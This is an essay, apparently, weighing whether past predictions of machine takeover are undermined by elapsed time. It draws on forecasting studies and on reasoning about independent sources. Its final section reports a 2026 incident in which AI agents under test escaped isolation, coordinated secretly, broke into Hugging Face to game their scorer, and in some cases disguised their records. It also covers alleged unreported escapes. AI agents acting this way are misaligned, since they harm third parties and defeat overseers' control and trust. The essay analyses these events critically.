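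Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, write that using the past to predict a safe future for AI "stands on shaky ground". They are right about the years without a disaster, but a sceptic can fairly reply that any failed prediction can be excused by saying that machines still lacked the necessary ability. This reply works best against writers who say that machines are about to gain that ability, because their claim can be proved wrong if the ability doesn't arrive.

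A takeover that killed everyone would leave nobody to look back on it, so anyone who counts the years without one will find an unbroken run, however large the risk was. Butler's prediction doesn't have this problem, because he expected machines to keep people alive, and those people would have noticed if it had come true.

### Dates, prophecies and conditions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, separate predictions that name a date from conditional ones, which say what will happen if something else does. A conditional prediction can fail only after its condition has come true. Butler's 1863 letter fits neither type, since he predicted that machines would rule without giving a date or a condition.

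Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, if built, would set off an intelligence explosion. He separately predicted such a machine by 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, and that prediction was wrong.

| Claim | Kind | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863: machines will rule the world | No condition, no date | Hasn't happened, so slightly less likely than it was |
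| Turing, 1950: by 2000, machines will pass his test of imitating a person 30% of the time | Dated | Missed |
| Turing, 1951: once machines can think, they will soon outstrip people | Conditional | People disagree about whether machines think |
| Wiener, 1960: if machines keep getting more capable, their dominance comes nearer | Conditional | Machines are more capable, but nobody can measure how near dominance is |
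| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine would start an explosion | Conditional | No such machine |
| Good, 1965: that machine will exist by 2000 | Dated | Missed |
| Cade, 1966: if one nation has a machine adviser of superhuman ability, its rivals must follow or submit | Conditional | No such machine |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence will be possible within thirty years | Dated | None by 2023 |
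| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025: if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods, everyone will die | Conditional | Nobody has built one |

The years without disaster count against the claims that gave a date and, more weakly, against Butler's, but not against the conditional ones. The sentence Anslow quotes as Wiener's failed prophecy is conditional, since it begins "if the machines become more and more efficient". Anslow has a stronger case against Wiener's prediction of mass unemployment. He reports that Wiener expected factories with hardly any employees to cause it, but more than seventy years later most working-age adults in industrial countries still have jobs.

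Years without a disaster count neither for nor against a conditional claim whose condition has never been met, because the claim has not been tested. Wiener's claim has a different weakness, since something can come "nearer and nearer" for centuries without arriving.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Most of the conditional claims are about a machine at least as capable as humans, so it matters how well people have predicted when one will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala, who worked at Bostrom's institute and at Yudkowsky's, studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

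The forecasters often disagreed by fifty years. But about a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, far enough away that nobody could prove the forecaster wrong soon. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

The data didn't support a popular theory that AI enthusiasts predict the technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

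They thought people were bound to be bad at predicting when human-level AI would arrive, because forecasters get no feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but nobody has ever learned whether a predicted date for human-level AI was right.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts did no better than anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet, and both agreed with her. They had read one column as showing who was an expert, but it showed whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, 54% of the predictions from researchers working towards general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers. The samples are too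 small to show which group was better, but the data no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference.

Grace's post appeared on the website of AI Impacts, a research project that studies such forecasts and has qualified the 2012 results in other ways. Its *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that predictions that have already failed tend to be early ones with short deadlines, so their resemblance to the whole collection is hard to interpret. The project's *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median predicted date between 2030 and 2037, depending on how the wording is read, so at least half the predictions haven't had time to fail. AI Impacts also found that surveys give dates about ten years later than those people volunteer in public, perhaps because people who expect AI soon are more eager to say so.

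Missed dates for human-level AI show that forecasters are bad at timing, but they leave open whether it will ever arrive. If human-level AI arrives in 2040 or never arrives, every forecast of an earlier year will have been wrong, so a long list of failures by 2026 fits both cases.

Optimistic predictions about AI have missed their dates as often as warnings have. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala mention a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade.

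Sceptics have been wrong as well. Those who said nobody would connect a dangerous AI to the internet didn't foresee how companies would behave. Yudkowsky feared AI more than almost anyone, but his early doubts about neural networks were also a sceptical forecast that failed.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases: the optimistic predictions of Kurzweil and of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field; the criticisms of AI by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle; and Omohundro's warning about AI drives. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that every type of prediction needs more uncertainty. This applies as much to people who are sure that superintelligence is centuries away as to those who expect it before 2030.

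### How hard the critics tried

A reader who commented on Anslow's essay drew the opposite lesson from the same history. The reader thought that such long-standing predictions of danger suggest "if anything" that the concerns are grounded, and that Wiener's generation merely underestimated how hard it would be to build such a machine. The reader could have added that critics tend to expose bad arguments sooner or later, so one that has lasted for decades is more likely than a new one to be sound.

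How much an argument's survival counts in its favour depends on how hard critics have tried to refute it. Doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years, largely because nobody ran a proper trial. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that sceptics have mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that hardly any scholarly work develops it rigorously. If so, the old arguments have faced few hard tests despite their age.

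Some of the criticism could not have refuted the arguments. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a common objection, which they call the Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and so draws attention away from the harm AI does now. They are not convinced. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear.

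The objection that warnings about machine takeover distract people concerns their effects. A warning could distract people and still be true, so an argument about machine takeover is no more credible for having withstood this objection.

Other critics have challenged the reasoning and changed it. Thorstad narrowed the claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown. Economists showed that the outcome Good said would "unquestionably" follow depends on a number he never estimated. In both cases a more modest argument survived, which is a reason to trust that argument but not a book's restatement of the original.

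Armstrong and Sotala suggest that readers judge a non-expert's prediction by imagining that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and try to reach the same verdict each time. Readers can do the same with dates, by imagining that Good published his paper last month, or that somebody wrote to The Press in 1863 with Wright's point about customers who prefer flattering machines. If the argument then seems much better or worse, the reader has been judging it partly by its age.

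### Eight witnesses or one

Readers who can't judge an argument for themselves may still be impressed by how many clever people have accepted it. Suppose a reader gives an argument a 1% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 99, and doubles those odds for each independent author who accepts it. Eight such authors would multiply the odds by 256 (2⁸) and raise the chance to 72%.

If all eight rely on one source and do no checking of their own, together they count as only one witness, so the odds double once and the chance rises to about 2%.

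For a chain of books that cite one another, the chance lies somewhere between these figures. Each later author could have rejected the earlier argument, so accepting it is some evidence in its favor. If the first author doubles the odds and each of the other seven raises them by a fifth, the odds rise about sevenfold and the chance reaches roughly 7%.

Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, and Barrat and Bostrom quote Good's passage on it, so a reader who finds the argument in all four has far fewer than four independent sources. Most people who read Good and weren't persuaded also didn't write books about the idea, which makes agreement look more common than it was.

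An argument has more support when writers reach it independently than when they copy it, but even writers who never read each other can share a source of error. Butler and Marshall both described evolving machines within ten years of *On the Origin of Species*. If the comparison with natural selection is misleading, it could have misled both.

Repetition by sceptics should be discounted in the same way. Freethink reprinted Anslow's essay, so someone who finds it on two websites has still read only one sceptic. Samuel's point that machines have no will does not become twice as strong because Pinker also made it.

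Readers who can follow an argument's reasoning themselves don't need to count how many books repeat it, because appearing in eight books doesn't make a calculation more correct. Testimony matters more for premises about how machines will behave, but one good observation of a real system may be better evidence about such a premise than a whole chain of books repeating it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

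In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot".

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

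The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had been set impossible problems, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, as it first seemed. According to METR, they already had a way to work out the answers but believed the scorer would reject any they had reached by cheating. They were wrong about the scorer, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their results.

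The two reports agree on most of this, but they are not independent. OpenAI supplied the records that METR studied and could remove confidential material from METR's report, and OpenAI's own account drew partly on METR's work. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also had so much material to review that it relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable".

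Hugging Face comes closer to being an independent source. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The reconstruction supports the account of what the agents did but not why they did it, since Hugging Face inferred that they were looking for solutions to the test.

| Older claim | How the incident compares |
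|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960: a machine may win on points and sacrifice what its owners care about | Close fit. The agents pursued a test score and broke into another company |
| Wiener, 1960: people may learn too late that it is time to use the off switch | Close fit. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days after Hugging Face had made it public |
| Omohundro, 2008: machines will gather resources as a means to other goals | Partial fit. Some agents sought access that might help the group, and others refused to take part |
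| Samuel, 1960: a machine's only aims are its makers' or follow from them | Partial fit. The test supplied the aim, but agents also took on goals from one another |
| Good, 1970: a machine will manipulate the people who control its switch | Not reached. The agents tried to fool an automatic scorer |
| Good, 1965: machines will design ever better machines | Not reached |
| Butler, 1872: people will be unable to do without their machines | Not reached. Staff stopped the test runs |
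| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025: a superintelligence will kill everyone | Not reached |

Other recent evidence has similar limits. The shutdown tests also showed models going too far in order to finish a task, and the measurements of AI-assisted research don't yet show a self-sustaining loop.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) thinks people have misread the incident. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. In her view, the system was never out of control, because staff could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball also objects to METR's talk of agents with "workstreams" and "coordinators", which he thinks draws attention away from the company responsible.

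Mitchell and Ball are right about the security. OpenAI found afterwards that agents were more than a hundred times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with the set-up it gives its customers. But Wiener's worry was that nobody would use a working switch in time. Poor security explains how the agents got out, and it would have let out any capable hacking program. It doesn't explain why agents with separate tasks worked together, or why some of them looked for ways to disguise their own records. Those details are better evidence for the older warnings than the break-in is.

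Other details count against simple versions of the warnings. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something (Cotra 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). If every machine protected its own goal above all else, as the chess robot does, these agents wouldn't have taken that risk. Some agents withdrew after reasoning that the attack was unethical.

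Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote an optimistic prediction, from an interview with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail catastrophically, and that people will presumably learn from the smaller failures. The July incident fits the first part of that prediction.

It is too early to judge the second. OpenAI delayed training new models and tightened its security. California has since sued the company, alleging that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times and disclosed only 27 of the cases. The state also alleges that on September 20, after the security changes, another agent escaped from its isolated environment during a training run. It says OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for two more hours. No court has tested these claims.

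People who know the July attack well still disagree about what it means for human survival. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in November that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI was close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The article adds that such incidents help people build better protection but don't show how often catastrophes will happen.

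Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. That figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how far away a full takeover is. She also expects that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation of their own running inside an AI company. Outsiders may have trouble checking this forecast, because a successful operation would go undetected.
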